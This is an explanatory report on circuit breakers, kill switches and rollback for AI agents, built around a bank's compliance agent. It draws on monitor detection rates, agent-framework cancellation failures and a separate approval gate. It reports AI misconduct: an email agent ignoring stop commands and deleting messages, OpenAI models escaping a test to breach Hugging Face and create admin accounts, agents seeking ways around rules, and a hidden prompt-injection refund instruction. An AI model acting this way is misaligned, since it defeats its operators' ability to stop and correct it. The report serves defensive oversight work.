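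Published results suggest the example is optimistic. *MirrorGuard* (2026), a defence for agents that operate a computer through its screen, stopped 5.13% of harmless tasks, and a stricter blocking system in the same comparison stopped 22.2%. At 5.13%, the bank would have 513 false trips a day.

Detection rates can also be much lower than 99%. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures for its automated monitoring, from its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Of 40 simulated attacks, each tried ten times, the monitoring missed 20 every time, caught eight every time, and caught the other 12 between one and nine times. The company's headline figure of 50% therefore seems to count an attack as caught if the monitoring caught it at least once. A live breaker gets only one chance to catch each violation, so the detection rate on a single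 trial is more relevant, and that was somewhere between 23% and 47%.

A fixed rule on a tool call can avoid most of this. If every message to a customer goes through one function, and the rule fails any run that calls that function, the software doesn't have to interpret meaning. With a complete trace, the bank would get about one trip a day, and it would not be a false alarm.

That only holds if the rule is right. Suppose the rule treats every address outside the bank as a customer's, and the agent properly sends 20 messages a day to the bank's outside lawyers. The breaker then trips 21 times a day, and 20 of those trips are false, which is worse than the classifier. But the error is easy to find, and one edit to the rule removes all 20 false trips.

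A formal proof doesn't prevent this kind of mistake, because it guarantees only that the software applies the rule as written. In one test in *LEANGUARD*, the rule let agents read data but not change it. This reduced the success rate of attacks that directly gave the agent malicious instructions from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also reduced the success rate on harmless tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. The success rate on harmless telecom tasks, which rarely require changing data, stayed at about 75%.

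Where the bank does need a classifier, it can confirm each alarm with a second check before tripping a breaker. If the second check also detects 99% of violations, wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms, and makes its errors independently of the classifier, there would be 0.98 true trips and 0.1 false ones a day, so 91% of trips would be real. Two models reading the same misleading text will probably make some of the same errors, so the gain would be smaller. Looking up a fact in the case system is therefore a better second check than asking another model.

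### Counts, scores and baselines

Another way to reduce false trips is to require several alarms within a time window. If ten false alarms are spread randomly over the day, an average of about 0.42 per hour, a breaker that needs two alarms in the same clock hour would trip falsely about 1.6 times a day instead of ten. But it would also miss most single violations. The day's one real violation would trip it only if a false alarm fell in the same hour, a chance of about one in three. Requiring several alarms works well for repeated minor faults, such as malformed requests, but poorly for actions that must never happen even once.

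Some breakers add up different signals into a risk score. Ugbomeh uses absolute limits for the clearest cases and a score for the rest:

risk = 0.2 × time + 0.2 × calls + 0.1 × tokens + 0.2 × injection + 0.25 × sensitive + 0.05 × writes

Each term runs from 0 to 1. "Injection" counts phrases typical of prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the agent reads), and "sensitive" counts passwords and similar data. The run pauses at 0.60 and halts at 0.80. But the code already halts on any sensitive data before it calculates the score, so that term is always zero in the calculation. The other weights add up to 0.75, so the score can never reach the 0.80 needed to halt. Even with injection and writes at their maximum, a run scores only 0.25 at the start and would pause only after using about 70% of its time, calls and tokens. Ugbomeh offers the code as a minimal illustration, but the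 same mistake could easily go unnoticed in production if nobody tests the halt with an input that should trigger it.

A breaker can also trip when an agent's behaviour differs from its baseline. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* suggests watching for sudden spikes in call rates and for unusually large data pulls. If an agent averages 100 record lookups an hour and the lookups are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, so a limit of 130 would rarely trip by chance. Real agents work in bursts, so they would need a looser limit.

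SC Media's *Sweet Security introduces AI agent blocking to stop unauthorized actions in real-time* describes a product that learns its baselines from more than a billion events a day and treats actions outside them as unauthorized. This is a good way to catch a runaway loop, but it can miss forbidden actions that are part of an agent's usual behavior. For example, if an agent has been emailing customers since its first day, those emails are in its baseline even if they were never allowed. The product could also block a legitimate action because it is new, such as the first proper filing of a new type of report.

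### One tool, one run or the whole fleet

A trip can block a single tool, a single run, all work for one customer, every run of one agent version, or the whole fleet. A false alarm disrupts more work when the scope is wider. The bank's ten daily false trips would stop the fleet for five hours a day if each halted it for half an hour, but would stop ten runs out of 10,000 if each blocked only its own run.

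A narrow stop may miss other runs that share the cause. If a line in the prompt led the agent to write to one customer, every run of that version has the same line. If the cause was an instruction hidden in a document, every agent that reads the document is at risk, whatever its version. Software can seldom identify the cause at the moment the breaker trips. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga says the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time".

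The bank's best first response is probably to block one type of action across many runs. After an agent emails a customer, the breaker can withdraw the email function from every agent that has it, while the agents continue to read records and write assessments. A false trip then does little more than delay some messages. If the investigation finds that the agent is following an attacker's instructions, the bank can widen the block.

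Commercial products offer several of these scopes. According to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*, Straiker's product can suspend one agent or revoke its access to particular tools and data, and CrowdStrike's can keep an agent from restarting on one computer or a group of computers. An administrator has to trigger CrowdStrike's switch, but Trust3 AI's can trip automatically when an agent's security score falls below a threshold. A breaker can stop one group of agents only if the operator can tell the groups apart. In IT Brew, Brian Trzupek of DigiCert advises companies to give each agent workload its own identity and manage agents in small groups.

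An operator can also narrow the scope before anything goes wrong by limiting the agent's tools, which prevents both true and false trips caused by the tools left out. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compares several defences on 76 test tasks. A classifier for prompt injection reduced attack success to 7.9%, but agents completed only 42.1% of harmless tasks, down from 67.1%. Having a model choose the relevant tools before each run reduced attack success to 6.5%, and agents completed 69.7% of harmless tasks.

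### When the checker itself fails

When a checker crashes, times out or loses access to its data, the surrounding program can fail open, letting calls through, or fail closed, refusing them. Suppose this happens in ten of the bank's 10,000 daily runs. Failing open would let through about one extra violation every 1,000 days if outages were unrelated to violations, but more if the two tend to occur together, which they easily could. A very long document could confuse the agent and also make the checker time out, and an attacker could write one for that purpose. The program should therefore block emails as well as filings when the checker fails, but it can usually let record lookups continue.

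*Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) tests a checker that accepts a proposed action by default, unless a model finds that the action doesn't fit the task or looks suspicious. The success rate of attacks stayed near zero when the defaults were reversed. The test used one benchmark and GPT-4o-mini, and it provides little evidence about a real outage, when the checker may return nothing for an hour.

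When the checker is down, the system can refuse calls without a trip. The checker is an ordinary service, so Fowler's timed breaker suits it, and calls can resume once the checker responds again. A person needs to review only the calls that went through unchecked.

### Responses short of a full stop

Operators can match the response to the seriousness of the violation. The rule language of Elkoussy and Perez has four severity levels. The lowest, "tolerate", logs a warning and lets the call run. The next two are the block-and-warn and soft-block settings already described. Block-and-warn lets a refused call through only if the agent repeats it exactly and immediately, so an agent that rewords a forbidden email is refused again. The highest level, "hard stop", refuses the call and ends the run immediately. The bank would want this for customer emails, but Elkoussy and Perez assigned no rule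 to that level in their main experiments, so the compliance scores in the previous section don't show how well stopping at the first violation works.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor called NEXUS that chooses among four responses: allow, block, ask the user to confirm, or return the plan to the agent for revision. Nine rules and an inspection of the tool arguments produce violations graded from low to critical. A statistical model also gives the plan a risk score ρ between 0 and 1, from features such as its length, its cost and whether it has irreversible steps. NEXUS then goes down this list and takes the first line that applies:

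1. Two or more critical violations: block.
2. One critical violation and ρ ≥ 0.75: block.
3. One critical violation and ρ < 0.75: confirm.
4. Any high-severity violation: confirm.
5. Any medium-severity violation: revise.
6. ρ ≥ 0.70: confirm.
7. Otherwise: allow.

To compare settings, Hossain and colleagues give each response a penalty: 0 for allowing, 0.1 for a revision, 0.3 for a confirmation and 1 for a block. They add separate penalties for allowing an unsafe plan and for interfering with a safe one. An operator could adapt these numbers, but if the bank's only qualified reviewer is busy, a confirmation may warrant much more than 30% of the penalty for a block.

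On 128 synthetic plans, NEXUS chose the right response 64% of the time, compared with 37% for rules alone. Both were equally good at telling safe plans from unsafe ones, so the risk score helped only with choosing the response. The result deserves some caution because the training, validation and test sets add up to 491 plans, but the benchmark has only 428, so some plans were probably in more than one set. On AgentHarm, an outside benchmark where harmful and harmless requests often use the same tools, the score did not help.

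Using line 3 to enforce the bank's ban on contacting customers would be a mistake. A short plan with one forbidden email could have a low risk score, and NEXUS would then ask a user to approve something nobody is allowed to approve. An absolute ban needs its own line at the top of the list that applies regardless of the risk score.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on what a tool returns. The agent first writes a plan, and a program verifier tests it against the rules. The verifier relies on a contract for each tool, for example that a payment tool always returns a confirmation number. During the run, a monitor refuses any call that would break a rule. If a call's result breaks the tool's contract, the monitor ends the whole run, because the proof about the plan no longer holds. This is a sound reason to halt, but the halt comes after the call has run. If the payment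 tool returns no confirmation number, someone has to find out whether the payment went out.

On 207 tasks with four models, agents under Soteria broke no rules, while the best baseline followed them in 93% of cases. Soteria's perfect score is almost guaranteed, because the monitor refuses any call the rules forbid. The increase in completed tasks, 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points over the best baseline, is more informative. When the monitor refuses a call, the agent can check the verified plan for another permitted step, so it is less likely to get stuck.

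### Offering the agent a safe alternative

The security company Check Point recommends this kind of help, which it calls steering, as the usual response to a forbidden action. According to the Finnish technology site ETN, Check Point says software should immediately stop agents that an attacker has hijacked, but it considers agents that are too determined to finish a task a much more common problem. For these agents, the software compares each planned action with the original task, blocks dangerous actions and suggests a safe way to continue. In Check Point's experiments, which used a research environment rather than a commercial product, suggesting an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as with no protection. ETN gives no figures, and Check Point sells agent security, so independent measurements matter more here.

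Those measurements mostly favour steering, though the results depend heavily on the check. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), one guard blocked something in 2.6% of harmless episodes, and 91.7% of all the episodes it blocked still reached a safe result. A guard that used a checklist blocked something in 24.7% of harmless episodes, and 64.6% of all the episodes it blocked reached a safe result. In 101 harmless episodes, the checklist never approved a call that the user had authorized, and 100 of those episodes failed. An agent can't recover from a wrong refusal if the guard keeps refusing the only correct next step.

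In *AgentGuard* (2026), three reviewers compared a coding agent's behaviour with and without a guardrail in 300 runs. The guardrail prevented an abnormal action in 129 runs, but in 55 the agent left harmless work undone. According to the paper, the main remaining problem is getting the agent to continue safely after a block.

Steering also gives the agent another try, which it may use to look for a way around the rule, as agents did in the customer-transaction study that Dantas and colleagues cite. Limiting retries solves part of this problem. The system in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) returns corrective feedback up to a set number of times, then permanently blocks the call and sends a person an alert with the full history.

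Check Point's distinction is hard to apply when the breaker might trip, because a hijacked agent and an overeager one can propose the same email. To avoid guessing, the bank can have its software block the agent's first attempt to write to a customer and tell it to list the missing records in its assessment, so that an employee can request them. An overeager agent will probably comply. If the agent tries again to reach the customer by any route, the breaker opens.

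## Kill switches and what it takes to stop a running agent

An open circuit breaker blocks new tool calls, but the agent's program keeps running, as does anything the agent has already started. A kill switch is supposed to stop all of this and prevent a restart. Axios points out that there is no single button for stopping powerful AI systems, which run across many computers. Even the bank's small agent depends on several programs, most of which keep running when one stops.

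### What a stop has to reach

Suppose a bank's agent submits a suspicious activity report that nobody approved, and an employee kills the agent's process one second later. The report has already reached the filing system, which accepts it and sends a confirmation number to a process that no longer exists. The report is now on file, but the agent's trace ends with a call that has no result. If the bank's software automatically restarts crashed programs, a new copy of the agent may read that trace, find no confirmation, and file the report again.

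A complete stop has to cover seven things:

| Part | What can happen if the stop misses it | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | The model keeps proposing emails and filings | End the program that runs the loop |
| Tool processes in flight | A tool that has started sending an email finishes sending it | End these processes separately, and find out what they completed |
| Queued jobs and retries | An email that failed at 11:05 goes out at 11:15 | Pause the queue and remove the agent's jobs |
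| Subagents | A subagent working on a related account writes to that customer | Record every subagent that a run starts, and end them all |
| Credentials | Any surviving process can still log in to the mail system | Revoke passwords and tokens, and replace any key that can create new ones |
| Network access | A surviving process finds another way to send data out | Block its connections from outside the agent's program |
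| Automatic restart | A new copy of the agent starts within seconds | Turn off the restart before ending anything |

It is safer to turn off restarts first, then cut off credentials and the network, and only then end the processes. If the bank ends the process first, the restart may undo the stop before anyone has revoked the credentials. Cutting the network means that a confirmation already on its way back may never arrive. The bank can accept that because it can look up the filing later, but it can't unsend an email.

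### An inbox agent that ignored commands to stop

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected it to her main inbox. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), Yue told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. It had performed well on a small test inbox for weeks, but on the larger inbox it started deleting emails without asking.

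Yue said the likely cause was context compaction, in which the software shortens a long history to fit the model's input. The instruction to seek approval got lost in the process, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*. Yue repeatedly sent commands to stop from a phone, but they didn't work, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces a message in which Yue told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on that computer.

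The accounts differ on how many emails the agent deleted. TechBriefly reports more than 200, OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports hundreds, and the AI Incident Database says only that the agent tried to delete emails. All appear to rely on Yue's posts.

Both of Yue's controls depended on the model. The approval rule was a sentence in the model's input, so it disappeared when the software shortened that input. A typed command to stop is also text, and it has no effect unless the model reads it and acts on it. Killing the processes worked because it didn't involve the model. To do the same from a phone, Yue would have needed a separate program on the Mac that could end the agent's processes on request. The agent afterwards promised that it would not happen again, but the promise gives little assurance because the software had just lost an instruction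 by shortening its input.

### Four guarantees, tested on six frameworks

Most developers don't write the agent loop themselves. They use a framework, a software library that supplies the loop along with controls to pause a run for approval, cancel it or limit its time. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether these controls actually stop actions. An operator would reasonably expect four guarantees:

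1. **Approval.** While a run waits for a decision, none of the actions it is supposed to hold take effect.
2. **Rejection.** A rejected action never happens.
3. **Resumption.** When a run resumes, each action happens at most once.
4. **Cancellation and timeout.** Once the caller sees that the run has stopped, nothing more from it takes effect.

An action counts as having happened when it reaches its commit point, so a cancelled tool may keep computing as long as it sends nothing. Khan derived the four guarantees from the names of the controls, the documentation and advice to developers. No framework formally guarantees all four, and some of the failures may be deliberate design choices, but they are still a problem for an operator who has clicked "reject".

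The tests used small programs with a fixed plan and no language model, and logged exactly when each action happened. The results were:

| Framework | Parallel action runs during an approval pause | Resumed work runs twice | Cancelled work still lands | Timed-out work still lands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
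| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before actions | Not tested | Yes | Yes, followed by a late error |

The failure with parallel tool calls is the most serious. A model can request several tool calls in one turn, and the framework may run them at the same time. Suppose the bank requires approval for filing but forgot to restrict email, and the agent requests both at once. The framework holds the filing but sends the email while the reviewer is still reading, so the customer learns about the filing even if the reviewer rejects it.

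A faster reviewer couldn't stop the parallel action, because it finishes within the same step that raises the pause, before the program can accept an answer. In one demonstration on LangGraph, a real web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before the test script rejected it.

Khan then ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, each with three to eight nodes, one approval gate and one to three actions. The pause stopped none of the 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the gate, but it held back all 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps and all 363 actions that came after the gate on its own branch. Developers can avoid much of the problem by requiring separate approval for every tool that can do harm, instead of relying on one pause to freeze the whole run, though they still have to recognise every such tool.

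LangGraph restarts an interrupted step from the beginning, so any work the step did before the interruption runs twice. If a step sends an email and then asks for approval to make a filing, approving the filing sends the email again. LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour. LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI avoid the repetition by keeping a record of completed work.

Whether cancellation works depends on how the tool is written. In Python, a framework can interrupt tools written as asynchronous code, which regularly hands control back to the main program. Many ordinary tools run in a separate worker thread that the framework can't interrupt. It then reports the run as cancelled while the thread completes the action. In JavaScript, even the asynchronous version completed its action after cancellation. An operator can't tell from a "cancel" button whether it will stop the action.

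The frameworks vary most on timeouts. OpenAI's SDK doesn't put its own timeout on a tool it can't cancel, which is inconvenient but avoids implying that the tool has been stopped. CrewAI reports a timeout only after the late action has taken effect. LangGraph's Python version and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan tested the usual workaround of setting one in the surrounding program.

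These failures also occur outside the tests. Khan found 13 public bug reports from other developers, of which five were about parallel approvals, six about repeated work and two about cancellation. None describes an action going through while someone was deciding on another action. Such cases may be rare, or people may seldom notice them.

### How often models trigger the parallel failure

The failure needs a model that requests two things at once. Khan ran four models on three tasks chosen because they tend to produce such requests, with each model completing 300 runs through LangGraph:

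| Model | Runs where an action took effect during the pause | Same runs with an external gate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 | 0 |
| deepseek-chat | 0 | 0 |
| Total of 1,200 | 215 | 0 |

The test workflow put the risky action on a branch beside the approval pause, so the action always ran when the model requested it together with another call. The 215 is therefore a count of how often these models grouped their calls on these three tasks, and it doesn't show that approval gates fail 18% of the time. The models, especially GPT-4o, are also old by December 2026, and newer ones may group their calls more or less often.

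On ordinary benchmark tasks, models mostly acted one step at a time. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude called tools on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. In 71 of these turns, the model requested an action that would need approval, and it never requested a harmless lookup in the same turn. GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in nine of its 52 such turns, but Claude never did.

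The habit breaks down when a task calls for two separate actions. On five such tasks, one of which was to release new software and notify the team, GPT-4o requested both actions together in all 500 runs. An attacker can also cause a model to request actions together. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a support ticket, and GPT-4o requested the refund alongside other calls in 95 of 100 runs, compared with 19 for Llama, seven for Claude and none for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In all 121 cases, the refund went through during the approval pause.

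This is enough reason for the bank not to rely on the model's habits. An overeager agent could easily set itself the task "File the report and ask the customer for the missing records", which involves two separate actions.

### A gate outside the framework

The external gate in these tests is SoundGate, a small program that Khan wrote to run separately from the framework. Before a tool does anything with an outside effect, it has to ask the gate, which works roughly like this:

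```
submit(run, key, needs_approval):
    if the run is cancelled:              refuse
    if this run already released the key: refuse as a duplicate
    if a person rejected the key:         refuse
    if needs_approval:                    hold until a person decides
    otherwise:                            release
```

The key identifies the action, for example "file report, case 4417, revision 2", and stays the same if the framework repeats the step. The gate would therefore block a second filing of the same revision, which the bank's original filing check wrongly allowed. If the software made a new key for every attempt, the gate could not recognise duplicates. A thread that survives cancellation can still try to send its email, but the gate blocks it because the run is on the gate's list of cancelled runs.

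SoundGate blocked every failure that Khan had reproduced on the six frameworks, as long as the actions went through it. In 20 τ-bench retail episodes, it let all 20 legitimate changes through, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds. Twenty episodes are too few to rule out a small effect on how many tasks agents complete.

Its main limit is that every action must pass through the gate, so, like Microsoft's deposit gate, it can't stop a tool that nobody connected to it. Khan's remedy is for the operating system to restrict each tool's network access so that the tool can reach only the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time someone uses it, which is much better than bypassing the gate unnoticed. Network restrictions don't cover a tool that writes to a shared folder for another program to pick up, so file access needs its own restrictions.

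The gate also can't recall an action it has already released.

Companies could instead move their agents to a durable-execution engine, which records completed steps so that a program can continue after a crash. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a widely used engine. Completed steps did not run again, even when a new process rebuilt the run from its history. But a parallel action still took effect during the approval pause, and timed-out actions still took effect. Cancelled actions did too, unless the tool regularly reported back to Temporal, because a tool can receive a cancellation only by reporting back.

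Temporal's behavior here is consistent with its documentation, which explains how it handles cancellation and timeouts and never implies that one waiting branch pauses the others. But a bank that rewrote its agent for Temporal would have fixed only the duplicate filings. When Khan connected SoundGate to Temporal, the gate held the parallel action there too.

### How OpenAI halted its agents in July 2026

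In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes in unusual detail how OpenAI tried to stop its agents.

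OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after an outage, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of an internal server for software packages. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but the tests resumed on July 7. A day later agents had reached the internet through the rebuilt server, and between July 11 and 13 they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

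The final halt took ten days:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 19, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual account activity |
| July 19, 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets |
| July 19, 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| July 19, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the active ExploitGym runs |
| July 20, 00:55 | Responders delete that administrator account |
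| July 20 | OpenAI blocks all new ExploitGym runs and cuts network access |
| July 23 | Staff report that everything using this family of models has shut down |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more saved version from the same family |

More than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first stop. If the bank's 10,000 runs a day were spread evenly, a delay that long would allow about 2,300 more runs.

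Ending the agents' runs would not have undone all their changes. On July 20 responders also removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created, ended six groups of containers they had started, and disabled 311 repositories they had used to exchange messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that another model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left and used it to create a new administrator credential. Revoking every existing credential would not have prevented this, because the model could still have used the key to create a new one.

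This account comes from OpenAI itself and describes a research environment with weaker safeguards than its products have. The bank's agent is unlikely to attack servers, but staff at any organization could make the same decision as the staff did on June 27. They knew which run was responsible and had the authority to stop it, but judged that they didn't need to.

In June, someone needed a reason to stop the run, but OpenAI has since changed the default. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Pausing by default is probably the most useful change for other companies to copy. OpenAI is also working on software that ends a test automatically if nobody answers the page, and on tools to halt everything in a given workload, agent type or test at once. It estimates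 that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, though an incident is much easier to detect when you already know what to look for.

### What kill-switch products can stop

Security companies now sell kill switches for agents that run on a company's computers. CrowdStrike says its Falcon Guardian product finds known agents and "shadow" agents (those employees installed without approval), enforces limits on their access, and contains threats before they spread. SC Media's *CrowdStrike unveils Falcon Guardian to secure AI agents* adds that the product keeps an inventory of agents on Windows and macOS and traces each action from the user's prompt to its effect.

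CrowdStrike's restart-blocking switch, announced in November 2026, can stop the agent loop and tool processes and block automatic restarts on the computers where it is installed. With it, Yue might have been able to stop the agent without running to the Mac mini. It is less useful for stopping a retry queued on another server or an agent that a supplier runs in its own cloud.

All such products are open to the objection that the hard part is knowing which agent to stop, and when. An inventory and a record of each agent's actions help a company find the right agent. They help less with timing, and OpenAI's staff had already found the right run in June. Before buying a switch, a company should therefore decide which events require someone to use it.

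### Who may use the switch, and how to practise

It should be much easier to get permission to stop an agent than to restart it. An unnecessary restart could send another email to a customer, which would be worse than delaying some of the bank's assessments with an unnecessary stop. The bank could reasonably let any trained employee on duty stop the agent, but require the agent's owner and a compliance officer to approve the restart. OpenAI's new plan also calls for settling in advance who may pause an activity, who decides whether to notify those affected, and who approves resuming it.

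The switch needs protection too, because an intruder who could use it could block the bank's filings. Approvals also need protection, so SoundGate requires each human decision to carry a code computed with a secret key. In Khan's tests, it rejected forged decisions, but it can't detect an approval made with a stolen key. If nobody answers an approval request, a separate program can reject the action after a set time.

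The bank should also practise stopping the agent, using a copy connected to a fake mail server and a fake filing system. The drill should include subagents, slow tools and queued retries. Someone presses the switch at a random moment, because most of the failures Khan found depend on what is in progress when the stop arrives. Staff then count everything that reaches the fake systems after the switch reports success, and the count should be zero. Thirty drills without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%, at 95% confidence, so it's worth automating the drills and repeating them whenever a tool or the framework changes.

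Even a very small switch can have bugs. Khan's random tests of SoundGate showed that a tool could get a held action released by resubmitting it without the approval requirement, and that a later approval would release it a second time. Ordinary tests had missed the bug, which Khan fixed.

### Work left half finished

After a stop, staff need to sort the interrupted actions into those that never left the bank, those that were sent and confirmed, and those that were sent but not confirmed. Once the agent is fit to run, staff can safely restart the actions that never left the bank. If a filing has no confirmation, staff should check the register of submitted reports before trying again.

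A card payment often takes two requests: an authorisation that reserves the money and a later one that collects it. Stopping an agent between the two leaves the customer's money reserved. SoundGate can hold each request for approval, but Khan notes that it won't undo the authorisation if someone rejects the collection. The operator therefore needs to choose which request requires approval and have a way to release any money left reserved.

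The bank's 30-day filing period also continues during a stop. If the stop lasts more than a few days, employees will have to take over the oldest alerts, so the bank must store the list of open cases somewhere that stays available when the agent is off.

### What the law asks of developers and of firms that use agents

In the United States, the most direct proposal targets the developers of the largest models. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, as H.R. 9917. The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, and applies only to companies that offer the technology to others, through a hosted service or similar means, and earn at least $500 million a year from it.

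Such companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, including a shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime, and defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials would give the order and the company would carry it out, so the government would not have its own switch.

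The bill excludes incidents that occur in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a structured test, so the company could argue that the incident would not count. But the damage occurred well outside the test, so the bill could also be read to cover it. The draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so its drafters probably didn't have that case in mind. Congress could remove the doubt by covering any test that affects other people's systems.

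The EU's AI Act places duties on both the providers of AI systems and the firms that use them, depending on what the system is for. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, including by interrupting them with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. Article 26 requires firms that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to suspend use if they have reason to believe that the system presents a serious enough risk.

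The EU AI Act treats scoring a person's credit as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so a European bank's anti-money-laundering agent may well fall outside the high-risk rules. Those rules were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

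The American bill would not require the bank to have a kill switch, because the bank only uses a model internally. But if the government ordered the bank's supplier to stop a model, the bank's agent could lose the model halfway through a case, and the supplier would have to warn customers only "to the extent practicable". The bank's queues would keep running, so an email that the agent had scheduled before the shutdown could still go out.

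## Returning the agent to an earlier version or saved state

A stopped agent processes no alerts, so the bank will soon want some version of it running again. If the violation began after a recent change, the quickest option is usually to return to the version before it. This can restore service before anyone knows the exact cause, and staff can investigate while the old version runs. But a rollback only helps if the fault is in something it changes.

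### What makes up a version

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) describes an agent's configuration as its model, prompt, memory and tools, the code that coordinates them, and the constraints on what it may do. The bank's agent also depends on the documents it searches and the routing rules that assign each alert to a version.

| Part | Example at the bank | What reverting it involves |
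|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier's model that analyses alerts | Requesting the earlier model by its exact name |
| Prompt | A line about chasing missing records | Restoring the earlier text wherever the bank stores it |
| Tool definitions | The description and code of the email tool | Restoring both together |
| Permissions | Access to the mail server | Keeping the stricter of the old and new settings |
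| Policies | The filing rule | Keeping the stricter rule |
| Retrieval data | The procedures manual | Restoring the documents and rebuilding the search index |
| Memory | A note that a customer still owes records | Removing what the faulty version wrote |
| Routing | The share of alerts each version receives | Resetting the shares |

These parts are often stored in different places. *AURA* (2026) describes a system of agents that keeps its prompts in a database, so that engineers can change them without redeploying the software. Redeploying last week's software in such a system would leave this week's prompts in place.

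It is also easy to revert the wrong part. In March and April 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of them in the model. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning, and added a prompt line limiting the length of replies. It released the prompt line alongside a new model, Opus 4.7, which would have been easy to blame. But when Anthropic tested the line separately, scores on one evaluation fell by 3% for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, so going back to the old model alone would not have fixed the fault.

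An agent's memory can outlast a rollback. If the faulty version saved a note that a customer still owes records, the agent may read that note under the restored prompt and write to the customer. Deleting the note may not be enough. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) warns that a deleted record can survive in data derived from it, such as a summary. Caches cause a similar problem when a server keeps using its stored copy of the faulty prompt until the copy expires.

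Restoring last week's copy of the whole memory would remove the note, but also everything useful added since then, perhaps including the record that the agent has already filed a report. It is better to label each entry with the version that wrote it, so staff can remove only the faulty version's entries and anything derived from them. This may take some custom work. In a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory and other stored state, Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability.

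A rollback can restore permissions that have since been withdrawn. If the bank withdraws the agent's email access on Monday and restores a complete copy of last week's version on Tuesday, the agent gets its email access back.

Restate, a software company, recommends making each deployment a complete, unchangeable snapshot of the code, prompts, tool definitions, guardrails and model settings. This makes it much harder to revert only part of a version by accident. The snapshot doesn't include memory or retrieval data, which can change while the agent works, so those would need separate dated copies.

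### An automatic rollback, step by step

In AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, the cloud provider Amazon Web Services makes automatic rollback the default when an agent breaches a quality threshold after release, and keeps manual rollback for edge cases. This is a sensible default, because a false alarm costs fairly little when the old version can take over the work. At the bank, it might go like this:

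1. At 09:00 the bank releases version 12 to 5% of new alerts. Version 11 handles the rest.
2. Software runs the same checks on both versions' traces and compares the results.
3. At 14:10 version 12 emails a customer. A hard-gate assertion fails and triggers the rollback.
4. The router sends all new alerts to version 11, and the software withdraws version 12's access to email and filing.
5. The software stops the runs that version 12 has in progress and lists their alerts for staff.
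6. The software confirms from new traces that only version 11 is running, and notifies the agent's owner.

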